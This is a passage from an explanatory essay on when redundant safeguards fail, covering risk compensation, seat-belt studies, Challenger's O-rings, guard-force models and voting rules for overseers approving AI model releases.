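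In passages reprinted by Farnam Street, Sagan argues that most organizations are under pressure both to produce and to be safe, so one that feels safer may use some of its new margin to produce more. His examples are driving faster, flying higher and producing more nuclear energy, which he says could reduce or even eliminate the expected gain in reliability. He also cites research on child-resistant aspirin bottles, which found that child poisonings increased because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. Ghaffarzadegan did not find that such overcompensation made extra guards backfire in his simulation, but the simulation tested only his version of the argument.

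### How much extra risk cancels the benefit

Suppose an organization carries out 100 hazardous operations a year, and each has a 1% chance of ending in disaster. It should expect one disaster a year. An added check then halves the chance to 0.5%. The result depends on how many operations the organization carries out afterwards:

| Operations per year | Expected disasters per year | Compensation |
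|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | None |
| 150 | 0.75 | Partial |
| 200 | 1 | Full |
| 300 | 1.5 | More than full |

The check reduces disasters only if the number of operations less than doubles. In general, a check that removes a share *s* of the risk stops reducing disasters once activity has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Weak safeguards are therefore the easiest to cancel. An 11% increase in operations cancels a check that removes 10% of the risk, while canceling one that removes 90% takes ten times as many operations. The same arithmetic applies if the organization keeps to 100 operations but makes each one more dangerous, for example by working in worse weather.

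The disaster rate per operation is 0.5% in every row. An organization that reported only this rate would seem to have halved its risk, even if it was having more disasters than before.

### Why people take the extra risk

Drivers want to arrive quickly as well as safely. If a safer car reduces the harm they can expect from speeding, driving somewhat faster is a reasonable choice, because the time saved is worth as much as before and the danger is lower. Similarly, when added protection makes operations safer, an organization that weighs the benefit of each operation against its risk will find some worthwhile that were previously too dangerous. The number of disasters still falls if each 1% cut in risk per operation leads to less than a 1% increase in operations. Even when the extra operations fully offset the cut in risk, the organization benefits, since the one in the table can carry out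 twice as many operations with the same one disaster a year.

But the benefit and the danger may fall on different people. Suppose seat belts cut a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 45%, but drivers who wear them have 10% more crashes of every kind. Deaths among these drivers fall by about 40%, but pedestrian deaths rise by 10% because the belts don't protect the pedestrians they hit. The economics blog Cafe Hayek (2006) makes this point about car safety rules, which can endanger pedestrians and cyclists.

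When added protection leads people to take more risks, everyone is safer only if the protection outweighs the extra risk for each person exposed to it, including bystanders. The protection also has to work as well as people think. If an organization doubles its operations because it believes a new check halves the risk of each one, and the check does nothing, it will have about twice as many disasters.

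### Cars and seat belts

In the 1960s the US government began requiring safety features in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and dual brakes (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the rules and compared this with the actual number. Peltzman and Strong recount in the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that Peltzman's research assistant could not find any benefit. Peltzman's 1975 article concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023).

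According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Peltzman found that driver deaths and injuries had fallen, but that accidents and pedestrian injuries had risen well above what he would have expected without auto safety rules. Added risk-taking would then have fully offset the rules' protection, with some of the harm moved from drivers to pedestrians. In his longer study, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman was more cautious about driver behavior, saying that the evidence was broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

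Other researchers soon disputed Peltzman's result, which depended on his estimate of what would have happened without the rules. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to several studies that had found large reductions in deaths among people in cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no compensation. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation, but much less than the direct benefit of the safety features.

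Seat belts allow a better test, because American states made wearing them mandatory at different times. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They looked separately at people outside cars, who can be killed by careless driving and get no protection from a driver's belt.

They also found a likely reason why some earlier studies had supported Peltzman. People are more likely to wear belts where driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison of states can make belts look harmful. In such a comparison, 1% more belt use was associated with 0.11% more deaths among people in cars. When they allowed for lasting differences between states, it was associated with 0.05% fewer deaths, and when they looked only at changes in belt use produced by the laws, with 0.13% fewer.

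Cohen and Einav estimated that each additional percentage point of seat belt use saved 136 lives a year. Raising use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the government's estimate of 5,536. They found no statistically significant effect on deaths outside cars, but a small effect could be hard to detect. About 5,000 people outside cars died each year, so a 5% increase would have meant about 250 more deaths nationwide.

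Drivers would have had to change their driving much more to offset the protection of seat belts fully. Cohen and Einav cite laboratory evidence suggesting that belts prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents. If so, people who started wearing belts would have had to crash 67% to 100% more often to cancel that benefit.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths in cars by 5% to 9%. Weaker laws, which allow a fine only if the police have stopped the driver for something else, had smaller and less certain effects. Most estimates again showed no effect on people outside cars. But when Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to populous states, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside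 cars after states strengthened their laws. Drivers may therefore compensate for the added protection, but probably not enough to cancel the benefit of seat belts.

Racing drivers seem to compensate more for added safety than ordinary drivers do. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One from 1963 to 1973, estimated that safer cars left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. This may be because a racing driver has much more to gain from speed than a commuter does. If so, organizations in close competition may also compensate more.

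### Challenger's second seal

Sagan's main example of overcompensation in an organization was the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. The joint had two rubber O-rings to seal it, the second as a backup to the first. Sagan argued that managers agreed to launch in unusually cold weather because they trusted the second ring.

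The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced doubts about this backup to 1977, when a test showed that pressure inside the booster bent the joint open instead of closing it. The second ring could then lose contact with the metal. The backup may have contributed to this problem, because fitting two rings required a longer metal part, which bent more easily.

In November 1980 NASA still classified the joint as "Criticality 1R", where the R stood for redundancy, although it warned in the same document that the second ring might not seal once pressure had built up. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, removed the R on 17 December 1982. From then on, NASA's official position was that failure of the first ring could destroy the shuttle.

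Many people continued to trust the second ring. The Presidential Commission's report shows that an engineer at Thiokol, the manufacturer, signed the form that began the reclassification, but some documents at Thiokol and Marshall still used the old classification long afterwards. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials approved an exemption for the joint in March 1983. Glynn Lunney, a senior shuttle manager involved in the approval, testified that he had assumed there would be a working backup "most of the time".

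This trust affected decisions about later flights. In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest launch until then. Hot gas got past the first ring in two of the main joints, and a second ring showed heat damage for the first time. NASA's top-level review before the next flight called the damage acceptable because of "limited exposure time and redundancy." By then, the joint had officially lacked a reliable backup for over two years. That summer, after finding that a first ring in another kind of joint had failed to seal, Marshall made the problem a formal constraint on launches. Its booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived the constraint six times in a row before Challenger's last flight.

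On the evening before that flight, when the forecast was about 26°F, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. Marshall's managers objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. According to Sagan, all four senior Thiokol managers changed their minds after a Marshall official reminded them of the second ring. One of them later said they had asked what would happen if the first ring was slow to seal, and "the answer was, the secondary O-ring would seat".

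Sagan preferred this explanation to two others. The first was that pressure to launch had led officials to bend the safety rules. Sagan replied that the officials had discussed the cold and followed the rules. The second came from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who argued that NASA's procedures and engineering culture had made it normal to accept risks unless someone could prove them extreme. Sagan objected that this did not explain why nobody insisted on more time to gather data. The political scientist Larry Heimann examined another factor, how NASA arranged its approvals.

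Sagan's account of that evening only partly matches testimony to the Presidential Commission. He wrote that the decision makers had not considered that cold might stiffen both rings, because no test had shown this. But Thiokol had tested the effect of cold in 1985. At 75°F an O-ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly also warned during the discussion that the second ring might not seal. In his account, published by the Online Ethics Center, he described his concern as a "fear of loss of redundancy".

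Other people had reasons for launching that did not involve the backup. Mulloy testified that he had expected the first ring to work by itself. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, said his team had felt they had to prove the booster would fail, and could not do so.

The earlier decisions are better evidence for Sagan, because officials cited the backup as a reason to accept damage they already knew about. Even Boisjoly said the second ring's ability to seal in the first fraction of a second had made him comfortable with flying in normal conditions. This does not prove overcompensation, since nobody can know whether NASA would have been more careful with a single ring.

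### Safeguards that get in the way

In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Donald Norman added what he called the "Dedicated Worker problem" to Sagan's list. If safety or security rules interfere with people's work, he wrote, "the most dedicated workers will defeat them." They prop open locked doors with waste baskets, or write down passwords that are too long to remember and leave them within easy reach. They do this because their deadlines are certain, while an accident or break-in is usually unlikely.

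Norman thought people often treat unlikely events as impossible. One pilot decided that his three engines could not all be failing, because the chance was one in a million. Norman replied that with about 7 million flights a year, one in a million is not nearly good enough. The multiplication rule can encourage the same mistake by producing a tiny probability that people then use to dismiss a real warning.

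Workers may defeat a safeguard because they find it a nuisance, not because it makes them feel safer. Sagan's aspirin example could fit either explanation, since parents might leave a bottle out because they trust the cap, or leave the cap loose because it is hard to open. An easier cap would help only with the second problem, and might make the first worse if parents trusted it as much and used the bottle more often. Norman doubted that more training would solve such problems, because they occur even among skilled and well-motivated people. He wanted designers to give people's behavior at least as much attention as they give the technical analysis.

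## Whether the losses can exceed the gain

Added complexity, shirking and overcompensation all reduce the benefit of an extra unit, but the unit may still help. The weak claim about redundancy is that extra units help less than the multiplication rule predicts, and the strong claim is that they reduce reliability. Anyone deciding whether to add a checker needs to know which claim applies, because a checker who is half as useful as expected may still be worth the cost.

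### How harmful an extra unit has to be

There is good support for the weaker claim that redundancy improves reliability less than it would if components failed independently. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, point out that redundant components rarely fail independently, for example because they bear the same loads. They add that redundancy still generally lowers the chance of system failure.

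Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, says common causes typically account for about a tenth of all failures. Suppose a unit fails 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures would disable every identical unit. Two units then fail together about 0.108% of the time, and three about 0.1001%. The second unit removes almost nine tenths of the risk and the third removes very little, so Jones thinks more than two or three identical units seldom add much. The extra units in this example do not increase the risk.

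For the strong claim to hold, the extra unit has to cause failures itself or make the other units worse. Suppose one working unit is enough, each unit independently fails with probability *q*, and a share *s* of those failures destroys the whole system. A second unit saves the system when the first fails harmlessly and the second works. It ruins the system when the first works and the second fails destructively:

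P(saves) = *q*(1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)

P(ruins) = *qs*(1 − *q*)

The second unit therefore does more harm than good only if *s* is above one half, however reliable the units are. A third unit has far fewer failures left to prevent, so it does more harm than good at a much lower *s*. The threshold is about 8% if each unit fails 10% of the time, and about 1% if each fails 1% of the time. Three units can therefore easily be less safe than two, though still much safer than one.

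In theory, shirking can also make the losses exceed the gain, as Cheng showed with a model of tasks in which most of the effort goes into getting started. The experimental evidence is weaker, because in the seizure experiment and the simulated flights with paired students, extra people added almost nothing but were not shown to do harm.

In a blog post about running large computer systems, Brooker (2019) gives four practical conditions for redundancy to help. The first is that the added complexity must not reduce availability by more than the redundancy increases it. The system must also be able to run with part of it broken, detect which components are healthy, and return to full redundancy afterwards.

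### Bunn: how fast guards slacken

Bunn's reply, one of several printed alongside Sagan's 2004 article in *Risk Analysis*, was about how much guards slacken as their numbers grow. Sagan had illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75% effective alone. He assumed that each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, which brings it to zero at six guards.

Bunn thought it more plausible that each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. He also tried a milder factor of 0.95, and a third model in which guards start at 10% effectiveness and encourage one another, so that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 1.2 until there are ten guards, and by 0.95 after that. Bunn drew these models as curves. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming that guards succeed or fail independently.

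| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Rise, then decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | over 99% | over 99% |

Bunn objected to the first model because many sites employ large guard forces, which experienced managers would be unlikely to do if each guard's effort collapsed once there were more than a handful of guards. The objection is reasonable but not conclusive, since attacks are so rare that managers could be wrong for decades without finding out.

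The table also supports more of Sagan's argument than Bunn suggested. With the factor of 0.85, a force of 14 or more is less effective than a lone guard. Even with 0.95, this happens at about 70 guards. Multiplying instead of subtracting delays the reversal but doesn't prevent it, because effort can still fall towards zero. If every guard maintains some minimum effort, a large enough force will always be better than one guard.

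Nobody has published data showing which curve is right, and Bunn thought it might differ between countries and types of site. ASSESS, a computer model that American planners used, could not settle the question. It drew on records of real battles between small units and was not designed to model shirking, so adding guards always helped in the model.

Bunn proposed that researchers use mock attacks to compare how guard forces of different sizes perform. American nuclear power plants and Department of Energy sites must already hold these from time to time, with weapons similar to those in laser tag. But the guards know when a test is happening and probably shirk less during it.

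He also questioned whether a single percentage can describe a guard force. A force that reliably defeats three attackers may have almost no chance against ten. An extra guard who makes no difference against a small attack could therefore help against a large one.

According to Bunn, Sagan acknowledged in his article that his arguments showed only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and he did not recommend against adding guards. Sagan argued that more guards could reduce security, but neither he nor Bunn could say how often they do.

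### Apostolakis: whether guards are backups at all

Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, objected that redundancy as Sagan discussed it had little relevance to protecting nuclear sites, and preferred to start by analyzing the risks. As Ghaffarzadegan summarizes the objection, one guard may not be able to do the job alone, so a second guard is not a backup for the first.

*Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012), a study of military planning, reserves the term "true redundancy" for identical units of which only the best result is needed, such as parallel communication links that carry the same message. It uses "expanded capacity" when the results of all the units count. For example, the United States entered the Second World War with five armored divisions and built up to 16, and it could use all of them at once. Guards are closer to true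 redundancy when they watch the same door for an intruder, and closer to expanded capacity when they fight off an attack together.

The arithmetic is different for expanded capacity. Suppose it takes ten guards to repel an attack, and each guard independently turns up and fights with 90% probability. A force of ten succeeds only 35% of the time, because all ten have to fight. A force of 12 succeeds 89% of the time. The 12 would do worse than the original ten only if each guard's reliability fell from 90% to below about 74%.

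Apostolakis's objection therefore makes the strong claim harder to defend for guards who fight together, since the first few spare guards are so valuable. Sagan's mechanisms still apply, though, because a guard in a large force can leave the fighting to others and an insider can open the gate.

### Carroll: design and operation

Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, was closer to Sagan. He distinguished the logic of a system's designers from that of its operators. A designer who requires two people to identify an aircraft counts two independent checks, but the people checking have a leader, a routine and limited time, and may treat the requirement quite differently.

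Carroll's example was the Black Hawk shootdown. He thought each F-15 pilot had assumed the other had identified the helicopters correctly, though the wingman's own account makes this less certain. Ghaffarzadegan credits Carroll with the view that redundancy's most important effect is to make people feel safe. If this is right, managers who judge a set of checks by its design will tend to overrate it, so they need to watch what the checkers do.

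### Yellman: which failures spread

In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) argued that an earlier article had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan identifies that article as Sagan's. Yellman divided related failures into cascading failures, in which one unit's failure causes another's, and common-external-cause failures, in which something outside the units disables both. He illustrated both types with the service record of jet engines on large airliners.

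Only cascading failures can make the losses from an extra unit exceed the gain, because the extra unit does not cause the outside events that disable several units at once. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are destructive. At that rate, a second engine would still help, but a third would do harm. Engineers can check whether he exaggerated by counting how often real engine failures spread.

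Yellman also thought that engineers usually handle related failures better with event-sequence analysis than with the more familiar fault trees. Event-sequence analysis follows how one event leads to the next, while fault trees work backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, noted that several influential articles had claimed that redundancy "backfires" through common-cause failures. That claim is too strong for failures with purely external causes.

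### Ghaffarzadegan's simulation

Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force to test Sagan's three mechanisms, because real data on nuclear security are hard to get. He presented the model at a conference in 2007 and published a journal version with the same main conclusions in 2008.

Ghaffarzadegan first models a site that needs ten guards and has eight. Managers hire whenever security seems below the target. If it seems 10% short, they aim for 10% more guards. Hiring takes about three months, and perceptions of security lag about six months behind the real level. With no side effects, hiring closes the gap. He then adds each of Sagan's mechanisms as a further feedback loop.

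Managers in the model can supervise ten guards properly. At that size, each guard has a 0.05% chance of being an insider, but the chance jumps to 1% once the force is 20% larger than the managers can supervise. Insiders strengthen the attackers, so the site needs more guards, and the managers hire them. In the simulation, security improved at first but began to fall before people thought it had reached the target. The table gives the results of the model's equations for forces of different sizes, leaving out the delays.

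| Guards | Chance that each is an insider | Guards the site needs | Strength as a share of need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.04% | 10.3 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 10.5 | 95% |
| 11 | 0.1% | 11.1 | 99% |
| 12 | 1% | 22 | 55% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 40 | 50% |

The twelfth guard does so much damage because the simulation combines an assumed sudden jump in the chance of infiltration with an assumption that a single insider raises the attackers' strength from 5 to 55, as much as 50 more outside attackers would. In Bunn's example, an insider only moved one fighter from the guards' side to the attackers'. If each insider in the simulation only doubled the attackers' strength, 12 guards would have 107% of the strength they needed and 20 guards would have 154%.

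The assumption isn't absurd, since an insider who can disable the alarms might be worth 50 attackers, but the result depends largely on it. Some evidence suggests that guards can be a serious insider threat. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. That figure does not give the chance that any one guard is an insider, or show that the chance rises as a force grows.

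Ghaffarzadegan's finding that shirking alone wastes guards without making the policy backfire holds only for the simulation's endpoint. Under his assumptions about effort, a force of 12 guards is weaker than one of ten, though still slightly stronger than the original eight, and about 17 guards are needed to match the strength of ten.

The simulated managers end up with about 17 guards because they notice improvements late. They are still hiring when the force reaches ten. Effort then falls, and they mistake the weaker security for a shortage of guards, so they keep hiring until the larger force provides as much security as ten guards did. Real managers who ran out of money at 12 or 15 guards would have less security than they had with ten. The extra hiring is also why shirking made the insider problem worse.

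The simulated managers overcompensate when security seems adequate, opening new hazardous facilities and using the existing ones more intensively. They open new facilities at a rate of about 15% a year when security seems to be at the target level, and stop expanding if it seems 15% below the target. The numbers of guards and facilities rise together, and security stays near the target. Managers also use the facilities less when security is poor, which makes the insider problem milder.

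As the guard force expands, it eventually becomes too large for managers to supervise, and infiltration then becomes a serious problem. In the journal version, Ghaffarzadegan found that this happened however strong the attackers were at first. In the conference version, weaker attackers only delayed it.

His measure of security also makes it easier to conclude that overcompensation does no harm by itself. It compares the guards' strength with the strength they need, so a site that doubles both its facilities and its guards counts as equally secure. But if each facility is as likely as before to be attacked successfully, the expected number of disasters doubles.

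Ghaffarzadegan chose these inputs to represent Sagan's hypotheses, and none of them is a measurement. The simulation can therefore show how the mechanisms might work together, but not how strong they are at any real site.

### Making an extra checker worth having

Several remedies can protect the benefit of an extra checker, although the evidence for them varies a good deal.

Managers can give checkers separate assignments, so that none of them can rely on another to cover what they neglect. Karau and Williams's review of loafing experiments supports this. But complete separation removes the backup. As a compromise, each checker can take responsibility for one area and recheck a random sample of a colleague's work, without the colleague knowing which items.

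Having checkers work without seeing each other's results has the best evidence, which comes from the Dutch breast-screening program. It also lets a manager estimate how many faults both checkers missed. Suppose one checker finds 40 faults and another finds 30, and 24 faults are on both lists. The first checker found 24 of the second's 30, or 80%, so its 40 are probably about 80% of all the faults, which would make the total about 50. The two found 46 between them, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if both tend to miss the same kinds of fault.

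Planted faults measure vigilance more directly, because the manager knows what was there to find. They can also reveal shared blind spots. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 of 200 planted faults. If their misses are independent, about two faults should get past both checkers. If 15 do, the second checker adds very little, catching only five of the 20 faults the first one missed.

For guards, the equivalent of a planted fault is a mock attack. Bunn considered mock attacks enormously valuable because they had exposed weaknesses that sites then dealt with, but this does not show that they make guards more alert on an ordinary night. He wanted independent teams to design tests of how the number of guards affects performance, because guard forces were unlikely to take seriously the idea that they might be shirking. The tests also have to stay secret, which the written test at Y-12 did not. Somebody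 has to think of each planted fault, so a good score is weaker evidence of protection against dangers that nobody has foreseen.

Individual accountability reduced shirking in Cheng's model and loafing in the experiments that Karau and Williams reviewed. It requires a separate record of each checker's work, which a joint signature does not provide. The records should include false alarms as well as misses, or a checker could avoid blame by objecting to everything.

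Finally, management has to grow with the number of units. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, security stayed close to the target when managers expanded their capacity to supervise along with the guard force. One would expect this from his assumptions, since poor supervision lets the insiders in. But Bunn's evidence about hurried recruitment at American nuclear power plants after the September 11 attacks suggests the same thing. Besides weakening background checks, some plants had apparently made existing guards work longer hours, shortened training and held down pay. Each of these could make the average guard less effective, and a site could avoid much of the damage by expanding more slowly.

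## Approval by all overseers or by any one of them

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that one checker's warning is enough to stop a danger, but under that rule one false alarm is also enough to stop something harmless. An overseer judging whether a developer should release an AI model can let an unsafe model through or block a safe one, and a miss rate measures only the first error.

Under conjunctive approval, a release goes ahead only if every overseer approves, so adding an overseer lets fewer unsafe models through but blocks more safe ones. Under disjunctive approval, any one overseer can approve a release, and adding an overseer has the opposite effects.

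### Three reviewers and three rules

Suppose three independent reviewers each pass an unsafe model 20% of the time and block a safe one 10% of the time. The last two columns of the table show the results of each rule for 1,000 models, 100 of which are unsafe.

| Rule | Unsafe models passed | Safe models blocked | Unsafe models released, of 100 | Safe models blocked, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
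| One reviewer | 20% | 10% | 20 | 90 |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% | 0.8 | 244 |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% | 10 | 25 |
| One approval is enough | 48.8% | 0.1% | 49 | 0.9 |

When all three reviewers must approve, an unsafe model is released only if all three mistakenly approve it (0.2³ = 0.8%), and a safe model is released only if none of them raises a false alarm (0.9³ = 72.9%). When one approval is enough, an unsafe model is blocked only if all three reviewers catch it (0.8³ = 51.2%). Of the three rules, only majority rule makes both errors less likely than a single reviewer does. Moving from majority rule to unanimity would prevent about 10 more unsafe releases but block about 219 more safe models.

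The rules also differ in how much damage one bad reviewer can do. If one approval is enough, a reviewer who approves everything lets every unsafe model through, while a reviewer who objects to everything stops every release if all must approve. Majority rule limits both problems, but one reviewer who approves everything would still raise the share of unsafe models passed from 10.4% to 36%.

### Adding shirking

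These figures assume that the reviewers work as hard together as they would alone. If each instead relaxes and passes 58% of unsafe models, all three will pass about 20% of them (0.58³ = 19.5%), which is no better than one careful reviewer. Cheng's model predicts this result when each halving of the miss rate takes the same effort.

The three reviewers also block more safe models than one careful reviewer does. If each relaxed reviewer still blocks 10% of safe models, the three together block 27%, while the careful reviewer blocks 10%. Perhaps more plausibly, a reviewer who skips the work simply approves the model. Each reviewer would then pass 58% of unsafe models if they properly examined only about half of all models. Together, the three would block about 15% of safe models, and about one model in nine would get three approvals without anyone having examined it.

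Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?*, a blog post about the separation of powers, describes a similar result for lawmaking. Several bodies can each veto a bill, and each examines bills closely only some of the time. Occasionally a bill passes without any of them examining it closely, and the outcome can be worse than if a single body had decided.

Reviewers have less reason to shirk when one approval is enough, because no one else can stop an unsafe model once they pass it. They are like the builders of Varian's city wall, who each have to keep up their own section. But even three careful reviewers pass 48.8% of unsafe models under this rule, so the added incentive to be careful doesn't make up for requiring only one approval.

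### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, a paper published in final form in 1986, compared the two rules as ways of organizing an economy. In what they called a hierarchy, a lower office passes the projects it likes to a higher office, and a project goes ahead only if both approve. In a polyarchy, two firms decide separately, and a project that one rejects can still go to the other. If a single reviewer approves a project with probability *p*, the chances that it goes ahead are

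hierarchy: *p*²

polyarchy: *p* + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p* − *p*²

The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones, however "good" is defined. The difference between the two formulas, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the chance that the reviewers disagree. Choosing between the structures means deciding whether to accept projects that get one approval and one rejection.

Two of the reviewers from the example above disagree about 18% of safe models and 32% of unsafe ones. Among 1,000 models of which 100 are unsafe, they would disagree about 162 safe models and 32 unsafe ones. A rule that releases these models is better than one that blocks them only if releasing an unsafe model does less than about five times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

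Sah and Stiglitz also proved that when good and bad projects are equally common and the stakes are equal, the polyarchy does better if a reviewer is more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one, and the hierarchy does better if the reverse is true. If reviewers never made mistakes, the same projects would go ahead under either structure.

These results assume that the reviewers' error rates are fixed. In the second half of the paper, each reviewer sees a noisy estimate of a project's value and chooses how high the estimate must be for approval. Reviewers in a hierarchy choose a lower threshold than those in a polyarchy, because each knows that the other also checks every project that goes ahead. In a polyarchy, one firm's approval is final, and the other firm has already rejected some of the projects it sees.

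Reviewers who set a lower bar may be examining each project just as carefully, so they are not necessarily shirking. Suppose half of all models are safe, the two errors are equally bad, and each reviewer gives a model a safety score. Safe models score two points higher than unsafe ones on average, and errors in the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The table shows the effect of requiring two approvals.

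| Arrangement | Unsafe models passed | Safe models blocked | Sum of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 15.9% | 15.9% | 31.7% |
| Two must approve, each with the same bar as before | 2.5% | 29.2% | 31.7% |
| Two must approve, each with the best lower bar | 10.3% | 12.1% | 22.4% |

If both reviewers must approve a model, adding a second reviewer who keeps the old bar lets fewer unsafe models pass but rejects more safe ones. When both lower the bar by about half a point, the pair makes fewer errors of each kind than a single reviewer using the old bar. But each of them now passes 32% of unsafe models, twice as many as that single reviewer would. If one of the two approves everything, the pair also passes 32%, so lowering the bar makes sense for one reviewer only if the other is actually reviewing the models.

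Letting reviewers set their own standard for approval can change which structure is better. With fixed error rates, a larger share of bad projects favors the hierarchy. But in an example where reviewers chose their standard, Sah and Stiglitz found that the polyarchy did better when fewer than half of the projects were good. Its two firms guarded against bad projects by becoming stricter, and one could still accept a good project that the other had rejected.

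The model leaves out several things that matter for safety oversight. Its reviewers make independent errors and can tell each other only "yes" or "no". A project's value is its expected profit, so the model treats an unrecoverable disaster like any other loss.

### How many approvals to require

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to a committee of *n* reviewers that approves a project if at least *k* of them do. If each approves independently with probability *p*, the committee approves with probability

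P(at least *k* approve) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* reviewers out of *n*. Setting *k* = *n* gives conjunctive approval and *k* = 1 gives disjunctive approval.

The best *k* depends on the reviewers' error rates, the share of bad projects and how bad each kind of error is. In the three-reviewer example, a safe model gets exactly two approvals 24.3% of the time and an unsafe one 9.6% of the time, a ratio of about 2.5. Whether two approvals should be enough to release a model depends on how rare unsafe models are and how much harm they do. The table shows the best rule for different assumptions about how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to block a safe one.

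| Share of models that are unsafe | One approval or no review | Two of three | All three | Release nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Under 7 times | 7 to 250 | 250 to 9,000 | Over 9,000 |
| 10% | Under 0.6 times | 0.6 to 23 | 23 to 820 | Over 820 |
| 50% | Under 0.07 times | 0.07 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 91 | Over 91 |

Someone who thinks one model in ten is unsafe, and that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than blocking a safe one, should want all three reviewers to approve. Someone who accepts the 100-fold difference but thinks only one model in 100 is unsafe should prefer majority rule. They disagree about vetoes because they disagree about how common unsafe models are. In the last column, even three approvals are too weak as evidence, and the remedy is better reviewers.

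Sah and Stiglitz proved that majority rule is best when reviewers are as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one and a project chosen at random would break even on average. They also found that when a committee grows, the number of approvals it requires should rise, but by less than the number of members added. A law that requires every overseer to approve therefore becomes too strict as overseers are added, at least if they remain as careful as before.

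### NASA before Challenger

Larry Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993) expanded Landau's theory of redundancy to include both errors, and applied it to NASA before and after the accident. For NASA, the errors are launching an unsafe shuttle and holding back a safe one. Requiring every unit in a chain to approve a launch protects against unsafe launches, while alternative routes to approval protect against needless delay. We therefore can't tell which error an agency is protected against just from knowing that it is redundant.

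On paper, NASA could launch the shuttle only if four groups agreed it was ready: the contractors, the NASA centers that managed each part of the shuttle, the program managers at the Johnson Space Center, and the officials at headquarters. If each group had independently approved 20% of unsafe launches, all four would have approved about 1 in 600 of them.

But officials at the upper levels depended on what those below told them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know Thiokol had originally recommended against launching. Their approval therefore added almost no protection against the danger from the cold. Thiokol's engineers also felt they had to prove the booster unsafe, so a lack of proof counted as approval.

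The offices responsible for safety lacked staff or expertise. The chief engineer, who was in charge of safety and quality for all of NASA, had a staff of 20. According to the Presidential Commission, one of them spent 25% of his time on the shuttle's maintainability, reliability and quality, and another spent 10%. Johnson had many safety engineers but lacked expertise on Marshall's hardware, including the boosters.

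NASA had also been cutting inspections while trying to reach 24 flights a year. An inspector told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that he was the only one left of five senior inspectors who had once shared his oversight role. The newspaper cautioned that there was no evidence linking the cuts to the explosion.

Heimann's theory gives a reason to look at how an agency arranges its approvals as well as how many it has. Applying the theory to one accident cannot prove that the arrangement caused it, because many other things about NASA changed over the same years. The Challenger evidence also shows a limit of any theory that treats each office as a separate check, since the quality of the later approvals depended on the information that reached those offices.

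### Who can stop an AI release

Most of the bodies that examine AI models in late 2026 can only advise, so AI oversight is far from a system in which every overseer must approve.

| Body | Can it stop or restrict a release? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Decides when, where and to whom to release a model |
| European Commission | Yes, in the EU | Can test a model, tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and impose fines |
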